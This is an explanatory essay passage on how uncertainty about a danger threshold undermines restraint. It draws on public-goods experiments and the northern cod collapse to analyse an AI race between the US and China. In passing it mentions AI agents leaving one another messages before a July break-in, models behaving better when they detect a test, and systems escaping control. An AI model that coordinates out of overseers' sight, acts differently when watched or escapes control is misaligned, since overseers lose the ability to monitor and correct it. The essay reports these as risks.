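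In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips, or 15 from each student. A student who expected the others to buy 15 had a selfish reason to do the same, because not buying the five €1 chips would save €5 but cause the €15 loss.

### Doubt about the loss and doubt about the threshold

Ten groups played this simple version. Ten more knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, ten knew only that the required total would be between 100 and 200 chips, and ten faced both kinds of uncertainty. After the students had paid, a computerised spinning wheel determined any unknown amounts.

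| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposal for the group | Average pledges, added up | Average payment by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Required total | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups more likely to fail, but all 20 groups that did not know the required total failed. Sixteen of them paid so little that they were certain to lose, and the other four had only a 7 to 20 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Two groups that knew both amounts also failed, each because one student paid far less than they had pledged.

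A group that did not know the total would have done best to buy 200 chips and rule out the loss, but only about a third of students in such groups proposed this. In a questionnaire afterwards, students explained that they had used their proposals to encourage others to pay and thought a lower figure would be more believable. They pledged slightly less than they had proposed and paid about half of what they had pledged. When the total was known, 98 per cent of students paid at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 per cent when only the total was unknown.

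This is discouraging for a government trying to judge a rival's promises. The students' pledges were reliable when everyone knew the threshold and had a selfish reason to keep their word, but not under the kind of uncertainty that surrounds AI.

The students' guesses about where the wheel would stop averaged close to the middle of the range, so wishful thinking does not explain the failures. Cautious students paid no more than bold ones, and most players did not regret their choices. The incentives most likely caused the failures. Governments, unlike the students, may also be too optimistic. Barrett and Dannenberg note that in earlier experiments, where people took from a shared resource of unknown size, greater uncertainty led them to overestimate the resource and take more. Racing is more like taking from a shared resource than paying into a fund.

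### Narrow and wide ranges

According to the theory in Barrett's *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012), the dividing line between narrow and wide uncertainty in the Magdeburg game is a range of about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2014 by comparing five versions of the game, each with ten groups and a required total that averaged 150.

| Required total | Groups that paid enough to be safe | Students who paid at least what they pledged |
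|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the range from 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by just five chips at each end eliminated this success. A €1 chip cuts its buyer's own expected loss by €1.50 in the narrower range, but by only 75 cents in the wider one.

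Payments stayed above zero, although pure self-interest predicts that they would fall to zero. In the widest range, many students bought all ten of their cheap chips and none of the expensive ones, so they exercised restraint as long as it cost them little.

A companion study, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), removed the €15 loss. Students still earned 5 cents for every chip their group bought, so the harm from buying too few grew steadily instead of arriving all at once. These groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups who knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and 151 for groups who knew exactly where it was. Fear of a threshold they could not locate therefore led groups to buy 28 more chips. These were worth €1.40 to each player, but the players almost always lost €15 anyway. Warnings about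 a danger threshold might likewise persuade governments to do more about AI accidents and the gradual loss of control, without stopping them from crossing the threshold.

These three studies provide less independent evidence than they seem to. All three have the same results for a known total of 150, and the same results for the range from 100 to 200, so they appear to report on the same groups of students.

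### When nobody knows the odds

The Magdeburg students knew that every total in the range was equally likely. Governments don't know the odds for AI, which economists call ambiguity. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) describes a longer game that recreated this ambiguity, with 300 students in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. After every round, they saw what the others had paid. If the group fell short, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left.

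Some groups knew that they needed €120. Others knew only that the requirement was between €0 and €240, and only some of these groups were told the odds. In one version with unknown odds, the researchers sent a student to another room to spread 50 balls across a grid as the student chose, without saying what the balls were for. Each ball stood for a possible requirement, and a draw at the end decided which one applied. The researchers did not know the odds during the game either.

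Groups that knew the requirement paid €121 on average, and all ten reached €120. Groups that knew only the odds paid about €100 on average, and 4 of 20 reached €120. When the odds were unknown, the average was about €84, and 1 of 20 groups reached €120. The published version, *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), describes the effect of ambiguity as particularly severe. But with so few groups, the gap in average payments between known and unknown odds could be due to chance. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups do worse with unknown odds in some studies, while other studies find no significant effect.

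The first round mattered a lot when the odds were unknown. In the version with the grid, the group with the lowest final total, €26, had paid €6 in the first round, while the group with the highest, €118, had paid €14. Nearly a third of all students in the experiment said they paid less than planned because others were paying little, while only 6 per cent paid more because others were paying a lot. If states behave the same way, early restraint that rivals can see is valuable, and it is hard to make up for a lack of it later.

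Cooperation also looks better in this game. When every requirement from €0 to €240 was equally likely, a group did best by paying €100, which gave it a 46 per cent chance of escaping the loss. Paying more would have left its members with too little worth protecting. Groups in that position paid €101. They often failed to reach €120, but they cooperated about as well as they could, unlike the Magdeburg groups that needed 200 chips and bought 77.

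### Warnings in the middle of the game

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as people approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this kind of early warning would restore cooperation. They ran the ten-round game in Australia with 240 people, who played in groups of six and started with $40 each. Ten groups knew that they needed $120, and 30 knew only that the requirement was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, ten of those 30 groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132.

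The vaguer warning had almost no effect. Given what they paid, groups with this warning had a 38 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups with no warning. The more precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Groups that received it had a 61 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, but with only ten groups, the increase could be random variation. Groups that knew the requirement from the start had a 90 per cent chance.

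People were not cautious even when the warning was precise. If everyone had paid $22, there would have been no risk, but groups aimed for about $20 each, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Only 2 of the 10 groups paid enough to be safe. A government makes the same mistake when it plans around the average of its advisers' estimates.

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to shrink to between 30 and 10 per cent of the threshold's value before people cooperate. These percentages are a poor guide to other cases. In the Magdeburg game, no group succeeded when the required total was known only to be within about 7 per cent of 150, yet in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment a warning accurate to within 10 per cent seemed to help. How precise a warning must be depends on what people stand to lose and what they give up by holding back.

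A warning might also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) had 750 people play an online game in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth 50 pence each. Some groups were first told that the requirement was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

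The news made people pay much more, but it came late. Groups had paid about 60 tokens by then and could pay at most 100 more, so nearly everyone had to pay close to the maximum in every remaining round to reach 150. Only 28 per cent of groups reached 150 after the vaguer warning and 36 per cent after the more precise one. Groups that had known from the start that the requirement was between 100 and 200 did no better, at 28 per cent. The warnings may have helped more groups to reach 100, the level they had originally expected to need.

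July's break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. It suggested that the danger was closer than many people had thought, without showing where it was. These results suggest that such an event will increase restraint, though perhaps not by enough.

Two other results from the 2026 experiment complicate the usual account. When groups knew that they needed 150 tokens, three-quarters of what they had, only 64 per cent of them met the target. Knowing where the threshold is may therefore not be enough if staying below it requires a very large sacrifice. Groups that knew only that the requirement was between 50 and 150 tokens contributed no less than those that knew it was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range was narrower than in earlier multi-round games. If so, moderate uncertainty may do little harm when restraint requires a fairly small sacrifice.

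### From students to states

The Magdeburg students stood to lose €15 each, whereas a government could face ruin. The absolute size of the stakes matters less than it might seem to, because the theory's dividing line depends on the loss relative to what players give up by holding back. But that ratio could be far higher for AI. If the students had stood to lose €150 each and nothing else had changed, the dividing line would have moved from about 16 chips to about 158, and cooperation would have been possible even with a range from 100 to 200. The students' failure is therefore weak evidence about governments that think losing control would be vastly worse than falling behind, but more informative about governments that see the two as comparable.

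Other features of the games made cooperation easier than it would be between rival states. A student's remaining money was worth the same however much the others had kept, whereas a state that holds back while its rival advances also falls behind that rival. All the players had the same resources and faced the same loss, so contributing equal shares was an obvious choice. The United States and China have no obvious way to divide the burden, and a smaller country may have little capability to give up. The researchers also told everyone in a group the same thing about the threshold, while governments can disagree about where it lies or whether it exists.

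Other differences suggest that states might do better than the players in these experiments. In groups of five to ten, each player could hope that the others would make up for a missing payment, which is harder to believe when only two states lead the race. States also deal with each other for years, while the games lasted one round or ten. In Hurlstone and colleagues' comparison, groups facing wide uncertainty had almost no chance of avoiding the loss in the one-round game and about a 42 per cent chance in the ten-round games. Repetition may have helped, although the games also differed in other ways.

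Barrett and Dannenberg never mentioned climate change to their students, so their results do not depend on the students' opinions about it. This makes the results easier to apply to AI, but the experiment also leaves out the public fear, moral argument and political pressure that might push a real government towards restraint.

The players could not spy on one another, but the researchers showed them exactly what everyone had paid. A government cannot see its rival's restraint so clearly, and may suspect that a public pause conceals secret work. The players also could not threaten or punish anyone who paid too little. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries have to add penalties of their own when the threshold is too uncertain to deter them by itself. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Sabotage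 under MAIM would also be a penalty imposed by other states, but none of these experiments tested whether penalties would have saved the groups that failed.

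## Comparing the race with fisheries that collapsed

Fishing nations have faced a choice like the one in these experiments, with whole industries at stake. They profit by catching more fish but may lose the stock if they catch too many, and they have to estimate where that limit is. One of the best-documented collapses is that of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, which supported European settlement there for centuries until Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

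### How a fish stock can have a threshold

A fish stock gains weight each year as fish grow and young ones join it, and loses weight as fish die naturally. The difference is the surplus, which boats can take without shrinking the stock. The surplus is small when the stock is very small, because few fish are breeding, or very large, because the fish compete for food.

In an invented example, a fish stock can reach at most 1 million tonnes. Without fishing, it grows by 100,000 tonnes a year at half that size, and by 64,000 tonnes a year at either 200,000 or 800,000 tonnes. Suppose boats take 64,000 tonnes every year. A stock that starts above 200,000 tonnes will settle at about 800,000, but one that starts below 200,000 will shrink every year until nothing is left. This threshold rises to 300,000 tonnes if boats take 84,000 tonnes a year, and disappears if they stop fishing.

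Some stocks may also have a threshold size below which they recover very slowly or not at all, even after fishing stops. Fish in a thinned-out stock usually breed more successfully because they have more food. But if they struggle to find mates, or predators eat a larger share of the young, breeding success falls along with numbers, which biologists call depensation. Nobody can observe the threshold without pushing the stock below it.

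Northern cod probably did not cross a threshold of this second kind. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) found that the remaining adults could still produce many potential replacements even when their numbers were low, and attributed the collapse to increased fishing.

### The fall of the northern cod

*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament, reports that boats took about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year in the century before 1950 without obvious harm. European trawlers then began catching cod where the fish gathered to spawn. The catch peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and had fallen to 138,000 by 1978. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* estimates that the stock of fish aged three and over shrank from 2.5 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 500,000 in the mid-1970s.

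In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and sharply reduced foreign catches there. It aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, which would let the stock grow. By 1984 the stock had reached about 1.2 million tonnes, and a government task force had projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. The table shows Emery's figures for selected years, in thousands of tonnes. The 1990 and 1991 figures are provisional.

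| Year | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 81 | 57 | 138 | 135 |
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 | 230 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 251 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 269 | 266 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 190 |

Fishermen working small boats near the coast began to doubt the official estimates in the mid-1980s, when their catches fell by more than a third while the offshore fleet caught more. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, suggests that government scientists might have heeded this warning if they had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working. The warning was unclear, though, since inshore catches had fully recovered by 1990.

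In late 1988 the scientists discovered that they had greatly overestimated the stock. Three of them, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, describe the error in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. The stock in 1986 had been only about 60 per cent of the size the scientists estimated in 1987. Harris concluded that since 1977 the death rate from fishing had been at least double the planned rate.

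Under the original strategy, the 1989 quota would have been 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's, but the fisheries minister set it at 235,000. In early 1990 Harris called for an urgent cut in fishing, which the minister rejected for that year because of the hardship it would cause. Even Harris saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. By 1991 boats could not catch their full quota, so the quota no longer limited their catch.

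In 1992 the spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. On 2 July the government announced a moratorium meant to last two years. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026).

Scientists still disagree about how much of this was due to fishing. The official model in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural deaths rose sharply in the early 1990s. At the peak rate, about 92 per cent of the older cod would have died within a year even without fishing. The water was unusually cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had also collapsed. But Myers and Cadigan (1994) point out in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?* that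 earlier evidence for this explanation assumed that survey errors were independent across ages and years, which is false if a bad survey misses cod of every age at once.

If natural deaths were the main cause, a quota of 125,000 tonnes might only have delayed the collapse. Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019) notes that there has been little analysis of what the deeper cuts would have achieved.

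### Why good catches hid the decline

The scientists estimated the stock partly from catch rates, meaning how much cod commercial boats caught for a given amount of fishing. This works if catch rates fall in proportion to the stock, but cod gather in dense groups that crews know how to find, so catch rates can stay high while the stock shrinks.

Suppose cod fill 100 patches of sea and a trawler catches 10 tonnes a day in any full patch. If the stock halves and the survivors crowd into 50 full patches, a crew that can find those patches still catches 10 tonnes a day. A research vessel that sampled all 100 patches would find half as many fish as before. The catch rate would fall only when full patches became hard to find, and by then most of the stock would be gone. Better equipment makes the decline even harder to detect from catch rates. If boats became 10 per cent more effective each year,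 their catch rate would almost double in seven years with no change in the stock.

Between 1978 and 1985, the catch rate for northern cod more than tripled. Baird and colleagues later attributed part of this rise to more efficient fleets. Research surveys always gave lower estimates of the stock than the catch rate did. The scientists assessing the stock had no good reason to give either measure more weight, and they usually settled on an estimate halfway between the two.

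Averaging two estimates of a fish stock can be dangerous when one is wrong. If surveys imply a stock of 600,000 tonnes and catch rates imply 1.4 million, the average is 1 million, and a catch limit of a fifth would be 200,000 tonnes. If the surveys are right, the fleet will take a third of the stock instead of a fifth.

The scientists also treated good and bad news differently. They suspected that cold water had caused the low survey results of 1984 and 1985, which made it easier to accept a very high result in 1986. The 1986 result strongly influenced the 1987 estimate but turned out to be the most misleading of the three. The scientists had reasons for each judgement, including an unexplained fall in other species in the same surveys.

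Researchers disagree about how much the reliance on catch rates contributed to the collapse. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, call this reliance a major risk and recommend continued investment in surveys. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* re-estimates the stock from surveys alone. It confirms that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the relationship that scientists assumed between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The catch rates helped to mislead managers, but better data might not have saved the fishery, because the government kept quotas high even after its scientists had corrected their mistake.

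The minister set the 1989 quota at 235,000 tonnes. According to the revised estimates, a catch of that size would keep the stock at about its current size, while 125,000 tonnes would let it grow. The minister could therefore follow a scientific calculation and still protect jobs, but only by giving up on rebuilding the stock. The quota also left no margin in case the new estimate was too high as well, or there was a run of bad years.

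### When the ocean moves the threshold

The Peruvian anchoveta, a small anchovy that factories grind into fishmeal, collapsed after a more sudden environmental change. In 1970 it supported the largest fishery in the world. Boats caught more than 12 million tonnes that year, well above the 9 to 10 million that scientists considered sustainable. In 1972 a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, cut off much of the cold, nutrient-rich water that feeds the anchoveta. Few young fish survived. The adults crowded into the remaining cool water near the coast, where boats at first caught them in huge numbers. By 1973 the annual catch was below 2 million tonnes, and it did not return to its former scale until the 1990s.

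The earlier example shows how a temporary shock can do lasting damage. With boats taking 64,000 tonnes a year, a stock of 250,000 tonnes is above its threshold of 200,000. If warm water halves the surplus for two years, the surplus is at most 50,000 tonnes a year during that time, which is too little to sustain the catch at any stock size. The stock falls to about 194,000 tonnes. When the water cools, a stock of that size produces a surplus slightly smaller than the catch, so it keeps shrinking unless boats take less.

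Overfishing and El Niño together did more harm than either might have done alone. A catch that looks safe in normal conditions may leave too few fish for the population to survive abnormal ones.

### Limits that cut the catch

After these collapses, many countries adopted reference points, which are stock sizes set in advance at which fishing should change. Canada uses two. Below the lower one, called the limit reference point, a stock is in the "critical zone" and at risk of serious harm. Above the higher one it is in the "healthy zone", and between the two it is in the "cautious zone". For northern cod, the points are 40 and 80 per cent of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. They are currently about 238,000 and 476,000 tonnes.

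A harvest control rule can then set the catch automatically, so nobody has to persuade the minister to cut it. Suppose boats may take 12 per cent of a healthy stock and nothing from a critical one, with the percentage falling steadily in between. They may take about 57,000 tonnes from a stock of 476,000, but only about 9,000 if the stock falls to 300,000. A 37 per cent fall in the stock therefore cuts the catch by more than 80 per cent.

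Such a rule depends on an accurate estimate of the stock. If scientists repeated the error of 1987 and reported 476,000 tonnes when the true figure was 60 per cent of that, the rule would allow a catch of 57,000 tonnes instead of about 7,000.

Canada's cod provide little evidence about whether automatic rules work. Northern cod has never had one, and the 2026 assessment gives the two reference points but no rule for how much boats may take at each stock size. Cod off Newfoundland's south coast now have a rule-based procedure for setting quotas, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports that they have been in the critical zone since 2000. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reports that cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been there since 1990 and were at 30 per cent of their limit in 2025. These two stocks show that a clearly defined limit does not guarantee recovery above it.

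Elsewhere, stocks that scientists assess regularly and governments manage closely have on average grown since the 1990s. But countries that follow strict rules usually also have better surveys and stronger enforcement, so the rules alone may not explain the growth. Peru gave a clearer example of restraint in 2023, when it cancelled the first anchoveta season off its north-central coast because surveys found too many young fish.

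### Reopening under a lower limit

The moratorium on northern cod lasted 32 years instead of two. The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995 and grew substantially only from about 2010. In 2023 government scientists revised their methods and lowered the limit reference point, which moved the stock out of the critical zone. One of the scientists, Paul Regular, told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a fisheries science website, that the amount of cod in the water had not changed.

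The government reopened the commercial fishery in June 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that the minister's department had recommended keeping the moratorium, while political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced a further increase to 59,000.

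By 2026 the stock had grown. The latest assessment estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70 per cent chance that it is in the healthy zone. If boats take about 64,000 tonnes a year, the model gives a 5 per cent chance that the stock will be back in the critical zone by 2029. But the model's estimates are still changing. A year earlier scientists estimated the 2025 stock at about 524,000 tonnes, and they have since lowered that figure to 449,000.

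The assessment also acknowledges that the stock's official status has tended to improve more than the quantity of fish justifies. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) objects that the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted a few years ago. Jake Rice, formerly the fisheries department's chief scientist, defends the lower limit, arguing that the old target was unattainable because the ocean can no longer support as many cod. Rice may well be right, but lowering the limit also allowed the government to do what the industry and local politicians wanted, which is a good reason for people with nothing to gain to check the calculation.

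### What carries over to AI

Rivalry played a part in both cases. European boats caught northern cod just outside Canada's 200-mile zone, and the European Community argued that it did not have to stop while Canada was fishing the same stock inside it. A state asked to pause its AI programme could make the same argument about a rival that had not paused.

But usually only 3 to 5 per cent of the cod were outside Canada's zone, and Rice says that patrols ruled out foreign overfishing as the main cause of the collapse. Canada controlled nearly all of the stock and still set quotas too high. A government with a secure lead in AI might also fail to stop in time, because its own companies, workers and regions would still press it to continue.

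Commercial success in AI can mislead as catch rates did. Catch rates measured how well fishing was going, and a fleet that was getting better at finding cod could do well while the stock shrank. Commercial success likewise shows how useful an AI system is, but not how close it is to the danger threshold. Outside testing by organisations such as METR is more like a research survey. If a developer's experience is reassuring and outside tests are not, officials should find out why before giving them equal weight. People working close to the problem may also notice it first, as inshore fishermen did, and as some OpenAI staff did when they saw agents leaving one another messages in May.

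Doubt about the threshold created similar room for bargaining. A higher cod quota protected jobs immediately, while the harm was uncertain and came later. A government that wants to keep up with a rival in AI has the same incentive to choose the more optimistic of two defensible estimates.

### Where AI differs

Fisheries scientists have many collapses to compare. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 and tested whether a shortage of young fish explained the collapses. They found no sign of a shortage. Researchers have no similar set of cases in which countries lost control of advanced AI, and if the loss were total, nobody would be able to use the lesson. Partial failures such as July's break-in are the nearest substitute.

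Some fish stocks recover when people stop fishing. Northern cod took decades to recover, but the Canadian government could at least stop the fishing. A government might not be able to stop an AI system that had escaped control, or erase rivals' knowledge of how to build one. Cod are also easier to study than AI models, because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

For rival states, the most important difference is national security. When Canada closed the fishery, it could pay laid-off workers at least $225 a week, and no other country gained power over it as a result. A state that halts its AI programme may have to accept a rival's military advantage, which money cannot offset. Stopping in time should therefore be harder with AI than it was with cod, unless governments are much more afraid of losing control than Canada was of losing a fishery.

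## Judging deterrence when rivals place the threshold differently

When Canada overestimated its cod stock, it mainly damaged its own fishery, but a government that overestimates how far it can safely go in an AI race endangers every other country, including those that judged the danger correctly. The two states in the earlier race avoided this problem only because they agreed on where the danger threshold might lie.

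### The more confident state sets the pace

Suppose both states have safely reached 35 on the scale from 0 to 100. As before, each unit of lead is worth 1 to the leader and −1 to its rival, and both lose 40 if either crosses the threshold. State A thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 35 and 65, while State B thinks the range is 35 to 95, again with every point equally likely. A state gains by advancing only while more than 40 units of its range remain, so A stays at 35 and B advances to 55.

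| | By A's estimate | By B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold may lie | 35 to 65 | 35 to 95 |
| Chance that B crosses it between 35 and 55 | 67% | 33% |
| Expected loss for each state from that risk | 26.7 | 13.3 |

B takes the risk of catastrophe into account when it decides to advance. If A stays at 35, B expects to gain about 16.5 units of lead on average and to lose 13.3 from that risk, so advancing is worth about 3 to B. Both states fear the same catastrophe, but A's estimate of the threshold restrains only A. It plays no part in B's calculation, so B would go just as far even if A were certain that the threshold was at 36.

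If crossing the threshold has immediate effects and B reaches 55 without anything going wrong, A can follow without further risk. A would then stop again, because it estimates that the next unit carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A would think both states had been lucky to reach 55, but someone who saw them stop there might conclude that they agreed about the danger.

More competitors make the problem worse, even if none of them is biased. Suppose each state's estimate is equally likely to be too low, about right or too high, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one state is overconfident is then one in three with a single state, 56 per cent with two and 87 per cent with five.

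A can still influence B. If B expects A to follow every advance at once, it will expect to gain no lead and lose 13.3, so it will do better to stay at 35. A could also offer concessions, such as easier access to chips. A expects to lose about 40 if B advances (27 from the risk of catastrophe and 13 from falling behind), while B expects to gain only about 3. That leaves plenty of room for a deal, although the prospect of concessions would give B a reason to sound more confident than it is. Sabotage is also tempting, because A would accept heavy losses to stop an advance that B considers reasonable.

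### Why estimates differ

Even experts with the same evidence disagree about where the threshold lies, and governments have different evidence. Each government knows most about the companies on its own territory. METR's investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written to one another before July's break-in, while Chinese officials had to rely on what METR and OpenAI published. A state with less capable systems has also seen fewer of the failures that appear only in more capable ones, so its own experience is more reassuring. These differences persist because evidence that would alarm a rival often reveals how capable a system is, which is a reason to keep it secret.

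Governments may also trust their own engineers more than a rival's. This can be reasonable, since the threshold depends on safeguards. But if B can go further only because its safeguards are better, A learns nothing about its own systems from B's safe arrival at 55, and would still face the full two-in-three risk if it followed. A government that is catching up needs to know why its rival was confident before it treats the rival's survival as evidence of safety.

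Where a government places the threshold also depends on how it expects AI to develop. Some AI scientists in China, like some in the West, doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. A government that accepted this view might regard even large improvements in language models as harmless and expect danger only after some future invention. It is unclear how much this view influences China's leaders.

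An official who wants to advance needs only one defensible estimate that permits it, and even strong evidence can fail to overcome that wish. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes how American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive samples from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Some senior American officials still "did not want to believe" that their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. Evidence about a danger threshold is much easier to dismiss than those samples because it concerns something that has not happened yet.

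### Observing a rival's position

Quick matching restrains B only if A can see B advance. The Modern War Institute essay argues that nothing like those paper filters will exist for superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know when the other has reached it or when recursive self-improvement has properly begun, and people may recognise the change only gradually. The danger threshold would be even harder to spot from abroad, because it depends on a rival's safeguards as well as its capability.

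AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this difficulty as a weakness of MAIM. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts that end before analysts understand them. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States.

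Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models but are probably harder to infiltrate than American laboratories, which have had lax security. Spying also creates tension, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false reports that understate its progress.

AI Frontiers mainly warns that such mistakes could start a conflict. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing project, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. But mistakes about a rival's position are dangerous even if nobody attacks. Suppose A and B are both at 40, but A's intelligence agencies report that B is at 55. A advances to 55, believing that it is catching up at no risk. By A's own estimate of the threshold, that move carries a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. If A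 instead thinks that B is further back than it is, A falls behind but does not directly add to the danger. However, B has more reason to advance if it expects nobody to notice.

Officials should be especially careful with claims that a rival is ahead, because these claims often come from people with an interest in going faster. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that American AI executives give competition with Chinese companies as a key reason for their urgency.

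In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would reduce such mistakes. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states guess at one another's abilities, and that faster, more open development could give them a common understanding of the risks. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is stronger for locating a rival than for locating the threshold. Openness would show A that B was at 55, but they could learn that 55 was safe only if one of them went there. Going faster would also leave less time for delayed harm to appear.

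In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, right or wrong. A government might attack because it feared that a rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if that was technically impossible. Better intelligence about the rival's laboratories would not be enough to prevent this if leaders misunderstood what the systems there could do.

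### Why a rival's warning carries little weight

Suppose A tells B that the threshold is certainly below 65. B thinks there is an even chance that this is true. But A would benefit if B stopped, so B has to consider whether A would say this anyway.

The effect of this warning depends on how honest B thinks A is. If B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A would give the warning even if it were false, the warning raises B's estimate of the chance that it is true only from 50 to 56 per cent, and B will go to 49 instead of 55. If B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of a false warning, the same warning raises its estimate to 91 per cent, and B stays at 35.

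Government A can make its warning more believable to its rival, B, by halting its own AI programme. Halting gives up an advantage that A would probably have kept if it thought the danger was remote. B could more easily dismiss the warning if A were still advancing. Even if A halts, B might suspect that it has run short of chips or is continuing in secret.

Chinese officials can read an American call for caution as an attempt to hold China back. When Amodei announced a slowdown in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security, ABC News reports. China's government objects to American export controls on semiconductors, arguing that they constrain Chinese companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Washington can be just as suspicious when China, which wants to catch up, asks for limits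 on the technology.

### American and Chinese positions in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve. In July, Asia Times (2026) described plans for the two countries' first official AI dialogue under Trump, with Bessent leading the American side.

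Trump was much more dismissive of AI risk in public than his government was in its diplomacy. In mid-September he called the risks of AI a "hoax" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That same month, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that American officials there proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

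Hours before the Washington summit on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He almost certainly meant leaving it free of new rules, though taken literally his words would mean freezing the technology. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) recounts that two days earlier Trump had told the United Nations that the US would reject any global mechanism to control AI. At the White House, Xi told him that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control.

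The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their private talks makes the two leaders sound closer. In it, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning. According to its later summary, which Lonergan quotes, the countries agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to create a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. Lonergan points out that the AI measures have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's development of AI.

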